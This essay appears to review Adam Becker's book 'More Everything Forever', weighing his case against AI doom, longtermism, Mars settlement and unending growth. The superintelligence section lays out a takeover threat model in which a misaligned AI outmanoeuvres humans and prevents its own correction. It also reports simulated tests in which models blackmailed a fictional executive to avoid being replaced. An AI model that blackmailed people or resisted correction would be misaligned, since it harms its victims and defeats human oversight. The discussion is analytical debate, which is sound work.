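# Adam Becker's "More Everything Forever" and its case against AI doom and longtermism

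## Who Adam Becker is and what the book attacks

*More Everything Forever* (2025), by Adam Becker, is about the futures that Silicon Valley's richest people and their favourite thinkers expect, in which artificial intelligence outstrips the human mind, people never die and trillions of humans live in space. Becker, an American science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues that these visions are implausible, immoral and useful to the powerful. He includes among them AI doom, the view that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone or end human control of the future. Many who hold this view regard the AI companies as their opponents, but Becker thinks both camps believe much the same story. Whether he is right to treat them together matters for most of what follows.

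### From cosmology to Silicon Valley

Becker grew up in New Jersey, studied philosophy and physics at Cornell University and took a doctorate in computational cosmology at the University of Michigan in 2012. For his thesis, according to his website, he studied how much physicists can learn about the arrangement of matter in the early universe from its arrangement today. He had never expected to stay in academia. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he said that he did the doctorate because he was not ready to give up physics, and that explaining science to people outside it suited him better than the academic job market. He has since written for the New York Times, the BBC, Scientific American and Quanta, among others. His training bears directly on what he writes about space and energy. He writes about AI as a journalist, though he has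 been science communicator in residence at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley.

His first book, *What Is Real?* (2018), is a history of the long dispute about what quantum physics means. He argues that personalities, politics and philosophical fashion helped one interpretation dominate. Most reviewers praised the book, but critics in Science News and the American Journal of Physics faulted its history and called its philosophy oversimplified.

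Becker once held one of the beliefs he now attacks, that humanity's future had to be in space. As a child he read his library's dinosaur books until none were left, then took home the space books from the next shelf. Those books and Star Trek persuaded him, he told Duran in *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, and he gave up the belief only gradually as he got older. In Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, he recalls finding many of the other ideas he attacks in science fiction by high school and hearing of the futurist Ray Kurzweil at college. He thought the ideas were bad and that few people took them seriously. Then technology billionaires began to give their proponents large sums of money, and Becker, who had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, found that people around him accepted the ideas without much question.

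The book grew out of an article Becker published in Undark in January 2019 about *Inference: International Review of Science*, a magazine funded by Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of the data company Palantir. *Inference* published creationism and attacks on climate science alongside ordinary articles, and in October 2018 it had run a hostile review by the physicist Sheldon Glashow of Becker's *What Is Real?*. Becker told Takver, in *Tech Billionaires' AI Space Empire Fantasies*, that the episode made him think about how seriously the public takes technology executives' opinions on science. He came to see a milder kind of climate denial across the industry, one that admits the problem but puts it off until a superintelligent machine or a move into space can deal with it.

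Since April 2026 Becker has also hosted *Dreaming Against the Machine*, a weekly podcast about what a realistic good future might look like. In the show's announcement, Multitude's *Imagine What a Good Future Would Look Like* (2026), he says he made it because whoever sets the terms of public talk about the future gains political power, so critics of the billionaires' visions need workable visions of their own.

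### How he researched the book, and when he finished it

Becker described his method in StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, a podcast episode with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. He began with what the futurists and executives had published. He judged claims within his own area of physics himself. For biology and the parts of physics he did not know well, he interviewed specialists and read their books. In *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, he told Riley that he also asked Christian friends what certain words meant to them, because much of the material reminded him of Christian ideas about the end of the world and he had grown up in a secular Jewish family.

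Some of the thinkers Becker criticises talked to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of AI doom, told him that humanity should aim for a world in which everybody lives in a mansion with robot servants. Becker also wrote to the chief executives, telling them that he was working on a critical book, and almost all of them refused to talk. A couple nearly agreed but changed their minds.

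Their refusal limits what the book can establish. Becker bases his account of what the executives believe on their essays, posts and interviews with other people, and at times on his own inferences. He opens with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", which proposed that governments should spread the wealth of AI companies among the public. Becker told Duran that the subtext, taken with Altman's other remarks, is that a single company would gather nearly all the world's wealth and hand out goods in return. That may be a shrewd reading, but it is an inference, and Altman did not answer it in the book.

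Becker turned in his final edits two or three days before the US election of November 2024. After that he could change only a word here and there. He told Hendrix that one of the last corrections concerned JD Vance, who had gone from running mate to vice president-elect. Basic Books published the book on 22 April 2025.

Becker finished the book when ChatGPT was not quite two years old, and AI has changed greatly since. His account of what AI systems can do describes the chatbots and image generators of 2024, so it needs checking against later ones. His arguments about what the word "intelligence" means, or about how long growth can continue, depend much less on when he wrote them.

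### The people he criticises

Becker's targets fall into several groups, which overlap in membership and money but disagree about a good deal.

Singularitarians expect a singularity, a point at which AI improves itself so fast that it transforms human life. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, has done most to popularise the idea, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades. He treats it as one case of a "law of accelerating returns" that he traces back through technology and biology to the beginning of the universe. If the trend continues, machines reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), matching people across the full range of mental tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, which is one of Becker's complaints. An AGI could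 then do the work of AI researchers and design a better version of itself, which could do the same. The process ends in superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Kurzweil dates the singularity to about 2045 and looks forward to it, because he expects people to merge with the machines and escape ageing and death. He regards this as a forecast from data that involves no faith.

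Kurzweil's hopes belong to a wider movement, transhumanism, whose members want to use technology to overcome human limits. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who defends the movement, defines it broadly in *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He counts as transhumanist any thought or action that assumes the human condition "is not final and fixed" and that people can improve it through knowledge and reason. Vaccines fit that definition, and Becker does not object to them. When Tyson pressed him on the point, Becker agreed that technology has made many things about being alive much better, but he doubts whether that trend can continue forever.

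The rationalists are a community that grew up around Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. They want to reason better by noticing common errors in human thinking, holding beliefs as probabilities, and using Bayes' theorem, a rule from probability theory, to revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for the singularity. He later concluded that nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, and that a superintelligence without it would kill everyone. He wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence. Journalists sometimes miss this change in his views. The introduction to the Truthdig interview calls him a "cheerleader" for AGI, which is nearly the opposite of his position.

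Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with their money or time. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord helped to found it at Oxford around 2010. Much of its money goes to causes such as bed nets against malaria. Some of its members, including MacAskill and Ord, are also longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. They reason that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, that there may be enormously many of them, and that some choices made today could affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. Longtermists therefore give great weight to existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about such risks, and MacAskill set out the moral case for longtermism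 in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Many effective altruists do not accept longtermism. Becker is interested in the movement partly because of its funding, since Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has been among its largest donors.

Becker also criticizes the billionaires who want to settle space. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, wants a million people on Mars by 2050, in a colony that could survive even if supply ships stopped coming. He presents it as insurance that humanity and what he calls the light of consciousness would continue if an asteroid or a nuclear war ruined the Earth. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rival rocket company Blue Origin, prefers giant rotating stations. *Um, Yeah, We're Not Colonizing Mars* quotes Becker describing the plan as a trillion people in cylinders, each with more room inside than Manhattan. The Space Review (2025) highlights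 the book's point that the design goes back to the physicist Gerard O'Neill, whose 1970s proposals impressed Bezos when he was a high-school student in Florida. Bezos argues that if humanity's energy use keeps growing at the present rate, within a few hundred years people would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so either growth stops or people move into space. He would then keep the Earth as a kind of nature reserve. Becker told Takver that the arithmetic is right but the plan does not follow from it.

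The billionaires in the book include Altman, for his promises about AI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Becker called his "least favorite person in the entire book". Andreessen wants AI developed as fast as possible and has no patience with people who warn about it.

### Technological salvation

Becker's targets include both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, so grouping them requires some shared principle. The one suggested in a Common Dreams summary, a commitment to "ever more rapid capitalist growth managed by tech billionaires", does not fit all of them. Yudkowsky wants to stop the most profitable technology of the age, and MacAskill's case for future people does not require billionaires to manage anything.

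Becker's own principle, technological salvation, is looser and fits better. It is the belief that technology will solve every human problem, including death. On this view, poverty, political conflict and climate change are engineering problems that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve. One of Becker's favourite examples is Altman's 2023 suggestion that a good way to deal with climate change would be to build a superintelligence and ask it for help. Becker answers that most of the technology already exists but political agreement is missing. He blames "engineer's disease", the assumption that someone who can solve one hard technical problem can solve hard problems of any kind.

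Believers in AI doom fit the pattern because, like Kurzweil, they expect AI to go from human level to something close to omnipotence. They differ from him over what it would do next, though many of them expect a future much like his if alignment succeeds. Becker rejects the shared premise, so he can dismiss both the hope and the fear. He told Truthdig that inevitable utopia and inevitable apocalypse "are just stories that we tell". His argument against salvation does not apply to fears that don't depend on that premise, such as the fear that companies might give AI control of weapons or power grids before it works reliably.

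Becker often describes the belief as a religion, with a god, a paradise and an end of days. When Duran raised the comparison, Becker agreed that resembling a religion does not make the singularity wrong, but said that its assumptions about intelligence and technology do. He does not think the believers are mostly frauds. He told Riley that Yudkowsky argues in good faith, that Kurzweil is mistaken but not lying, and that Bezos, who has talked about space colonies since high school, probably means at least some of it. Becker sees their sincerity as part of the problem, because people easily believe an idea that makes them rich and casts them as heroes.

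Becker makes three arguments against visions of technological salvation, all of which appear in the short description of the book on his website. He argues that the visions will not come true, that they would be wrong to pursue even if they could, and that they serve those who already hold power by making a "hunger for power" look like concern for humanity. Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed* summarizes the first two arguments as "implausible and morally fraught".

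The parts of Becker's case are separate claims, and evidence against one may leave the others unaffected or even strengthen them. If superintelligence arrived, Becker would have been wrong about the most important prediction in the book, but his worry about who controls the machine would become more urgent. He told Hendrix that even if Altman is right about when superintelligence will arrive, it could solve global warming only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that".

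## The dispute over superintelligence and AI doom

Becker thinks that neither the singularitarians nor the believers in AI doom have shown why AI would overtake humans and keep improving. He objects to how they talk about intelligence, their use of past trends, their hopes for language models, and the assumption that a machine could go on improving itself. He made most of these objections in 2025, and evidence from 2026 bears on some of them.

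### Becker's objections

Becker complains most often that nobody has clearly defined AGI. In April 2025, he told Hendrix that AGI and superintelligence were "extraordinarily ill-defined" and that he did not think general intelligence was "a thing". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. In an undated interview about the new book, Becker told Duran that this definition leaves out much of human life, such as taking a walk with a friend. He thinks intelligence is complicated, and said on StarTalk that it is "not one number". He told Riley in 2025 that a world-class string theorist would not necessarily make a good researcher on ageing, even after retraining. If he is right, "more intelligent" has no single meaning, and a machine cannot simply increase its own intelligence.

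Becker still sees value in AI research. He told Riley that it is worth finding out what kind of machine, if any, could do everything humans do. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*, Kurzweil, one of his opponents, admits that definitions of AGI differ and gives his own, an AI that can do what an expert in every field can do. Still, loose definitions make forecasts hard to check, and Becker expects companies to announce AGI whatever they have built. The objection is weaker against a warning, because people can find out whether a machine writes better software or makes better plans than they do without agreeing on what intelligence is.

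Becker's objection to extrapolating trends applies mainly to Kurzweil. His chapter on the singularity, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), quotes Kurzweil's forecasts that AI will do everything a human can by 2029 and will have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, but Becker notes that some independent estimates are much lower. In MaRS's *Infinity quest*, a podcast episode recorded in December 2025, Becker says that Moore's law was never a law of nature and that chip companies decided to keep the trend going. On StarTalk, he pointed out that this took more and more money. Transistors also cannot shrink below the size of a silicon atom. Exponential trends always end, he told MaRS, "especially when you're in a closed system like the Earth". He also doubts that the present is unusual, because he thinks technology probably changed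 fastest in the late 1800s, when people who had known nothing faster than a horse or a boat got the telegraph and then radio.

Becker is right that the trends must end, but we can't infer from that when they will end. A quantity that doubles every year for ten more years and then stops will still have grown about a thousandfold. AI could level off below human ability or far above it. The end of Moore's law would not determine when AI stops improving either, because the gains come from better software as well as better hardware, as Kurzweil told TWiT.

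Becker also made his most technical argument in the MaRS episode. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text. He said that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, took in many thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still wrote badly, whereas a baby learns to speak from far less. His figure is much too high for GPT-2, which learned from about 40 gigabytes of text, perhaps seven billion words. It is closer for later models, which learn from trillions. He argued that predicting the next word cannot be enough, because the model lacks context about the world. Adding cameras and a robot body afterwards would not help, he said, because a machine would have to grow up interacting with its surroundings. He also said that the brain is not a computer, and that people compare it to one for much the same reason that earlier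 generations compared it to a clock, a hydraulic system and a telephone network.

Becker concluded from this that language models and the chips they run on were reaching their limits. He cited Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, who expected another "AI winter", a period in which progress and investment dry up. He said someone might find a fundamentally different approach "tomorrow", but that he would not bet on it. The comparison with babies shows that language models learn wastefully, but not how capable they can become, since a company with enough text and computers can make up for the waste.

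Becker's last objection, which he made to Duran, is that believers in a self-improving AGI assume without justification that more intelligence makes it possible to build a more intelligent machine. He thinks diminishing returns are plausible, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If each step takes twice as much research as the last, an AI must double the speed of research at every step just to keep progress at the old rate. Progress accelerates only if the AI speeds up research by more than the difficulty increases.

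### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky does not appear to have responded publicly to *More Everything Forever*. He set out his case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), written with his colleague Nate Soares, and Becker reviewed that book scathingly in The Atlantic. In October 2025 Becker discussed it on video with his friend David Karpf, a scholar of internet politics. Karpf says in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* that the book's basic problem is that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot define intelligence and dismiss the difficulty. Becker and Karpf also disliked the book's futurism and its blustering style, which reminded Becker of a precocious teenager.

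The complaint about definitions is easy to check. When a New York Times reviewer made a similar one, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines "superintelligence" on page 4 and "intelligence" on page 20. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. Adler was not answering Becker or Karpf, and he accepted that readers might take issue with the definitions, though a critic who does so has to say what is wrong with them.

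Yudkowsky and Soares also claim less than many of their critics suppose. Raymond Arnold, who broadly agrees with them, quotes their thesis in *The title is reasonable*: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They are not confident about when that might happen, so someone could accept everything Becker says about language models and still accept the thesis. The journalist Matthew Yglesias holds close to this view in a comment that Mowshowitz also reproduces. He doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but agrees that releasing one with present knowledge would be profoundly dangerous.

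Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and shares most of their fears, restated the argument after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus summarized it as a claim that any AI smarter than people would inevitably try to eliminate them. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts it in three steps:

1. Superintelligence is a real possibility and could come soon.
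2. A sufficiently capable AI built with anything like current techniques would in effect pursue some goal as far as it could, and would rearrange the world in ways that probably leave no room for humans.
3. If its makers got the goal wrong, they would find out too late to stop it, so for now nobody should build one.

The second step depends on how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's answers score well in training. They do not write the model's aims into it, and they cannot tell from those numbers what it will aim at in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet it produced people who like sucralose and use contraception, which would have been hard to predict. The economist Robin Hanson replies that we can learn something about what a mind will want from past selection.

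Mowshowitz expects an indifferent AI to destroy humans because they are in its way, just as humans destroy many things they have nothing against. He argues that the most effective plan for almost any goal would not include people. Earlier AI systems did not cause this problem because they were too weak to carry out such plans.

Most of the dispute concerns the third step. Marcus thinks that humans could fight back and might win, and that the scenario in the book depends on too many unlikely events. Mowshowitz answers that a superintelligence would try many routes at once and need only one to work. He adds that a large chance of humans losing is reason enough not to build it. Hanson suggests that people might instead have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the good ones.

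Clara Collier raises a related doubt in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. She writes that most researchers who worry about extinction are much less convinced that a single AI will suddenly become able to defeat everyone. Some expect several competing systems to grow more capable over years, which would give people chances to catch them misbehaving. Mowshowitz replies that Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on a sudden explosion in capability, and that their story does not include one. If he is right, Becker's objection to unlimited self-improvement misses their argument, because ordinary research could produce an AI able to outmanoeuvre humanity.

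The argument has a weakness however its terms are defined. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Evolution does show that training for one thing can produce a desire for another, but it cannot show that nearly every goal an AI might acquire would be fatal to humans. Mowshowitz calls the two men overconfident, and in *Book Review*, his full review of their book, he says he would change "everyone dies" to "everyone probably dies".

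### David Wood's strawmen

David Wood, a British futurist who has long written about the singularity, found Becker's treatment of AI infuriating. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, Wood (2025) agrees with much of Becker's book, including that technology leaders overrate their abilities outside their own fields, are naive about colonies on other planets, and disregard their critics out of moral certainty. But he thinks Becker reaches his conclusion about AI by refuting weak versions of the case for concern, and he gives several examples.

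As his first example, Wood says Becker assumes that engineers must completely understand the brain and copy it in detail before they can build a superintelligence. Wood replies that developers now grow AI systems through training, and the systems acquire abilities that nobody specified. Wood somewhat overstates Becker's position. In December 2025 Becker accepted that a new approach might work, and he did not say it would have to copy the brain. But his reason for betting against such an approach was that computers differ from brains, which is a good reason only if a machine has to work like a brain to match it.

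Wood also objects to Becker's claim that Becker's opponents reduce intelligence to a single quantity. He writes that chimpanzees might take comfort in knowing that no single measure captures how humans outdo them, but humans would still control their fate. Becker's description fits Kurzweil, who talks of multiplying intelligence a billionfold, but not someone who worries only that AI will escape human understanding and control.

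Kurzweil bases his predicted dates on exponential curves, so Becker is entitled to attack them. Wood answers that the exact shape of progress matters less than whether AI can get good enough to help design further AI. He lists ways it might, including specialized chips, synthetic training data, new designs and step-by-step reasoning. Becker's remarks about silicon atoms do not address most of these.

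According to Wood, Becker also dismisses the danger as hypothetical and suggests that an AI able to examine its own thoughts would be kinder. Wood points out that clever, self-aware humans can be psychopaths. Becker does call the danger unreal. Socrates (2025), in *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech's Future Myths*, quotes him saying that "we are solving imaginary future problems while the world burns". The idea that AI would be kind matters much less to him than the claim that superintelligence is not coming, which he relies on in interviews.

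Wood's most serious charge is that Becker treats uncertainty as a reason not to worry. Becker's book draws on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. According to a chapter summary, *More Everything Forever a new book critique of EA*, she objects that surveys about AI risk leave AGI undefined, question unrepresentative groups and collect probabilities that have no basis. Those are good reasons to distrust any particular estimate, but they do not show that the risk is small. Wood compares Becker to people who deny the danger of climate change because the forecasts disagree. Becker would dislike the comparison, since he regards climate change as a far more urgent problem. He could fairly reply that climate scientists have measurements and tested physical models, and that nobody can prepare for every catastrophe that someone imagines. Still, he admits that a breakthrough could come at any time,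 so he needs to say how unlikely it would have to be before governments could ignore it.

Finally, Wood accuses Becker of setting aside people's views on AI because they have said foolish or offensive things about other subjects. His examples are Musk's plans for Mars and some remarks about race by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to make superintelligence a serious academic subject. Becker did tell MaRS that technology leaders lack the expertise to judge the ideas they believe in. That is a reason not to trust a forecast just because Musk or Altman made it, but it doesn't refute the arguments themselves or apply to experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who shares the concern.

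### Evidence since the book came out

When Becker finished the book, people could argue about AI improving AI only in theory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since published measurements from inside Anthropic, a leading company that makes the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

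The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

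Even the low end of METR's range fits badly with Becker's view in December 2025 that language models were near their limits, and with the forecast of an AI winter that he cited. Progress at Anthropic, at least, continued and probably sped up. His claim that nobody has justified the idea of AI improving AI is also weaker now, because the first part of that process seems to be happening.

Becker's doubt about unlimited improvement still stands. METR measured how fast a company improves its models when AI helps its researchers, and even a doubled pace can slow later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Becker's point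 about Moore's law applies here, since chip makers kept their trend going for decades before costs and physical limits slowed it.

Faster research also does not prove that AI will kill everyone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, though METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

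The evidence on misbehaviour bears more directly on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. In simulated tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, so the tests do not measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

Becker told MaRS that he hesitates even to apply the word "behaviour" to a language model. But blackmail would hurt its victim whatever one calls it, and people can see that without a definition of general intelligence. The tests support the claim that developers cannot yet reliably choose what their models will do. They are weaker evidence that a first failure would be the last, since the researchers caught the blackmail and could study it. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect people to be able to correct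 a model this weak, but they worry about the first model strong enough to prevent correction.

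## The dispute over longtermism, endless growth and space

A longtermist who thinks AI doom very unlikely may still want to spend a great deal on preventing it, because so many people might live later. Suppose ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and a research project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. One millionth of ten trillion is ten million, so the project would save ten million lives in expectation, which means the average if the gamble could be repeated many times. If the same money spent on malaria nets would save 20,000 people, the research looks 500 times better.

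Becker attacks this reasoning in his fourth chapter. According to Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, who summarized and criticized the chapter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Becker objects that tiny shifts in guessed probabilities lead to very different advice. In the example, nobody could tell whether the project lowers the risk by one in a million or by one in ten billion. At one in ten billion, it saves only 1,000 lives in expectation, and the nets are 20 times better. The project might also do harm, perhaps by drawing attention to a dangerous technology. If it raised the risk by one in a million, the expected loss would be ten million lives.

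Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. Del Río dislikes such arguments as much as Becker does, but he thinks they are hard to avoid for anyone who wants to maximize the total of good experiences and puts numbers on guesses.

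The objection has less force when the probabilities are large. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If all of that were a risk of extinction, reducing it by a hundredth of its value would save about 13 million of the people alive today in expectation, so the case for doing so would not depend on counting future generations. But the one in six is also a guess, and Becker does not accept it.

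Becker interviewed Ord and Anders Sandberg, a futurist who worked at Oxford, but not MacAskill. None of the three appears to have replied publicly to the book, so most responses to this part of it come from the EA Forum and reviewers.

### The time of perils

Ord's high estimate is a problem for the longtermist calculation, which depends on humanity lasting a very long time. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to survive only five more full centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six. An extra century is well worth having, but it contains billions of lives rather than trillions.

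Longtermists can avoid this result if the present is a "time of perils", meaning that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Becker adopts the philosopher David Thorstad's case against that hypothesis. Thorstad sees little evidence that the danger will pass soon, and even less that it would then stay low for as long as the calculation requires. He says that to last a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk of no more than one in a billion a year, which he finds implausible. Even at a constant risk of one in a billion a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 37%. At one in 100 million a year, it is about one in 22,000.

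Thorstad doubts that treaties or a world government could keep the risk so low. Some longtermists hope that a superintelligence would foresee and prevent nearly every danger, but he says most outsiders would find this idea "gag-inducingly counterintuitive".

Longtermists don't need humanity to last a billion years, however. At roughly the present rate of 130 million births a year, 130 trillion people would be born in a million years. With an annual risk of one in a million, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving that long. Ord's estimate of one in six per century is equivalent to about one in 550 a year, so the risk would still have to fall about 1,800-fold and stay that low.

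One commenter on Del Río's post gave a reason to expect such a fall. If people lived in several settlements that could each survive alone, a disaster in one would not end humanity. If each settlement has a one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance of failing each year, and the dangers are independent, the chance that all *n* settlements fail in the same year is 10^(−5*n*). (The comment misprints the exponent.) With two settlements, that is one in ten billion, which is below Thorstad's one in a billion.

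The commenter admits that settlements could also fail in different years. Without replacements, ten settlements would all be gone after about 290,000 years on average. The argument therefore works only if survivors establish new settlements faster than old ones die. The commenter expects an advanced civilization to do that in a matter of years.

Shared dangers are harder to deal with. People who can travel between planets can also send weapons between them, so one war could reach every settlement. A hostile AI could pursue people wherever they went. If such dangers carry a risk of one in a million each year, the total yearly risk cannot fall below that, however many settlements there are. The commenter accepts that hostile AI is an exception, but expects it either to strike within a few centuries or to become very unlikely. That comes close to assuming the time of perils, which the settlements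 were supposed to explain.

### Settling Mars

The reply also depends on settlements that can survive without the Earth, and Becker doubts that anyone can build them. He told StarTalk that people on Mars would receive about as much radiation as in open space, because the planet has neither a protective magnetic field nor a thick atmosphere. The actual dose is somewhat lower because the ground blocks radiation from below, but it is still far higher than anywhere on the Earth's surface. Settlers could shelter underground, but they would still have to make their own air. They would also have to bring their food, because Martian soil contains perchlorates, toxic salts that would poison crops. If something went wrong, they might wait more than a year to get home.

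Musk's goal of a million settlers on Mars by 2050 makes all this harder. Becker describes the plan as one rocket launch a day for years. If each ship carried a hundred people, more than ten times the largest crew ever flown, a million settlers would need 10,000 flights. At one a day, that would take 27 years, so Musk would have had to begin in 2023 to finish by 2050, even without cargo flights. Musk has also proposed melting the Martian ice caps with nuclear weapons to thicken the atmosphere, but Becker says the caps hold far too little frozen gas.

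Becker does not think Mars would work as a refuge either. He told Truthdig that more asteroids hit Mars than Earth, and that Earth was still nicer than Mars after the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some mammals survived that impact, but none could live unprotected on Mars. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, Becker writes that after another such impact everyone on Earth would probably die, but everyone on Mars "would definitely die" without supply missions.

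Ćirković answers that Becker treats Musk's present plans as if nobody could improve them. He argues that any settlement would depend on Earth at first, and that the sooner this stage begins, the sooner it will end. This is a fair reply about the distant future, but Musk promises a self-sufficient colony by 2050. A well-stocked shelter on Earth would also protect people from most disasters, at much lower cost. Ćirković further accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling space settlement impossible while warning that it will waste resources, but these claims are consistent, because people can waste resources attempting something impossible.

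The Space Review's reviewer agrees that Mars is a dreadful place to live, but objects that Becker confuses what engineers cannot do now with what they can never do, and compares the problem to building an F-35 fighter jet in 1925. Becker is inconsistent on this. He told Truthdig that people might live on Mars one day and that he had been careful to say so in the book, and his evidence supports this more cautious position. But Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025) quotes him telling an audience, "We're not going to go to space", and he writes near the end of the book that "We aren't leaving Earth".

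The reviewer also corrects Becker's history of O'Neill's space stations. Becker blames their failure on the mass driver, an electric launcher for throwing material into space. But O'Neill meant it for use on the Moon and asteroids, and nobody has built one at full scale, so it could not have failed. The reviewer instead blames high costs and a Space Shuttle that never became cheap to fly.

### Why growth has to end

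Bezos wants to move into space so that energy use can keep growing. Becker replies that even in space, this growth could not last long. The physicist Tom Murphy did the calculation in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011). He started from world energy use of 12 terawatts and assumed growth of 2.3% a year. He chose that rate, a little below the historical 2.9%, because it makes energy use grow about tenfold each century.

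The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some 3 × 10¹³ times Murphy's starting figure. If energy use grew tenfold every century, it would match the Sun's output in 1,350 years. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, so matching its output would take another 1,100 years. If the observable universe has about 3 × 10²³ stars as bright as the Sun, energy use would match their combined output 2,350 years after it matched the Sun's.

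| Energy supply | Years until energy use would equal it |
|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 400 |
| The Sun's entire output | 1,350 |
| Every star in the Milky Way | 2,450 |
| Every star in the observable universe | 3,700 |

The last figure hardly depends on an accurate count of the stars. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) puts the power of all those stars at 10⁴⁶ watts, thousands of times less, but this brings the date forward by only 400 years. In his interview with Hendrix, Becker also used a growth rate of 3%, at which it takes about 2,900 years. In practice, growth would have to slow much earlier because nothing travels faster than light. In 3,700 years nobody could get further than 3,700 light years from home, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across.

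Growth would reach its limit even sooner on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Becker told Takver that this waste heat would boil the oceans. Bezos could take this as another reason to leave Earth, but at 2.3% growth a year, even capturing all the Sun's light would allow only about 950 more years of growth.

Faster growth causes trouble sooner. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses a paper by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, who estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its use has recently grown by about 15% a year. If that continued while other uses grew by 2.5% a year, AI would need as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2060.

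Tyson objected on StarTalk that computers keep getting more efficient. Efficiency could let the economy grow for a while without using more energy, but that growth can't continue forever if everything people make or do requires some minimum amount of energy. Becker is therefore right that nobody can have more of everything forever.

He told Hendrix that many of the people he criticises miss this point, but some people close to the movement had already made it. Vinding (2020) used Murphy's figures in *The future of growth* to argue that growth must fall almost to zero. Sandberg discussed physical limits with Greenberg (2024) in *Physical limits and the long-term future*, eight months before Becker's book came out.

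The calculation also leaves longtermism largely intact. A stable population could live on Earth for a million years, using no more energy each year than people use now, and still add up to more than a hundred trillion lives. Bezos would probably call this stagnation. *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, a favourable review of Becker by a physicist who writes about space ethics, quotes Bezos warning of a "stasis world" of population control and energy rationing. The reviewer finds this ironic, since people living on a space station would have to recycle and ration more strictly than anyone else.

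### Climate change and existential risk

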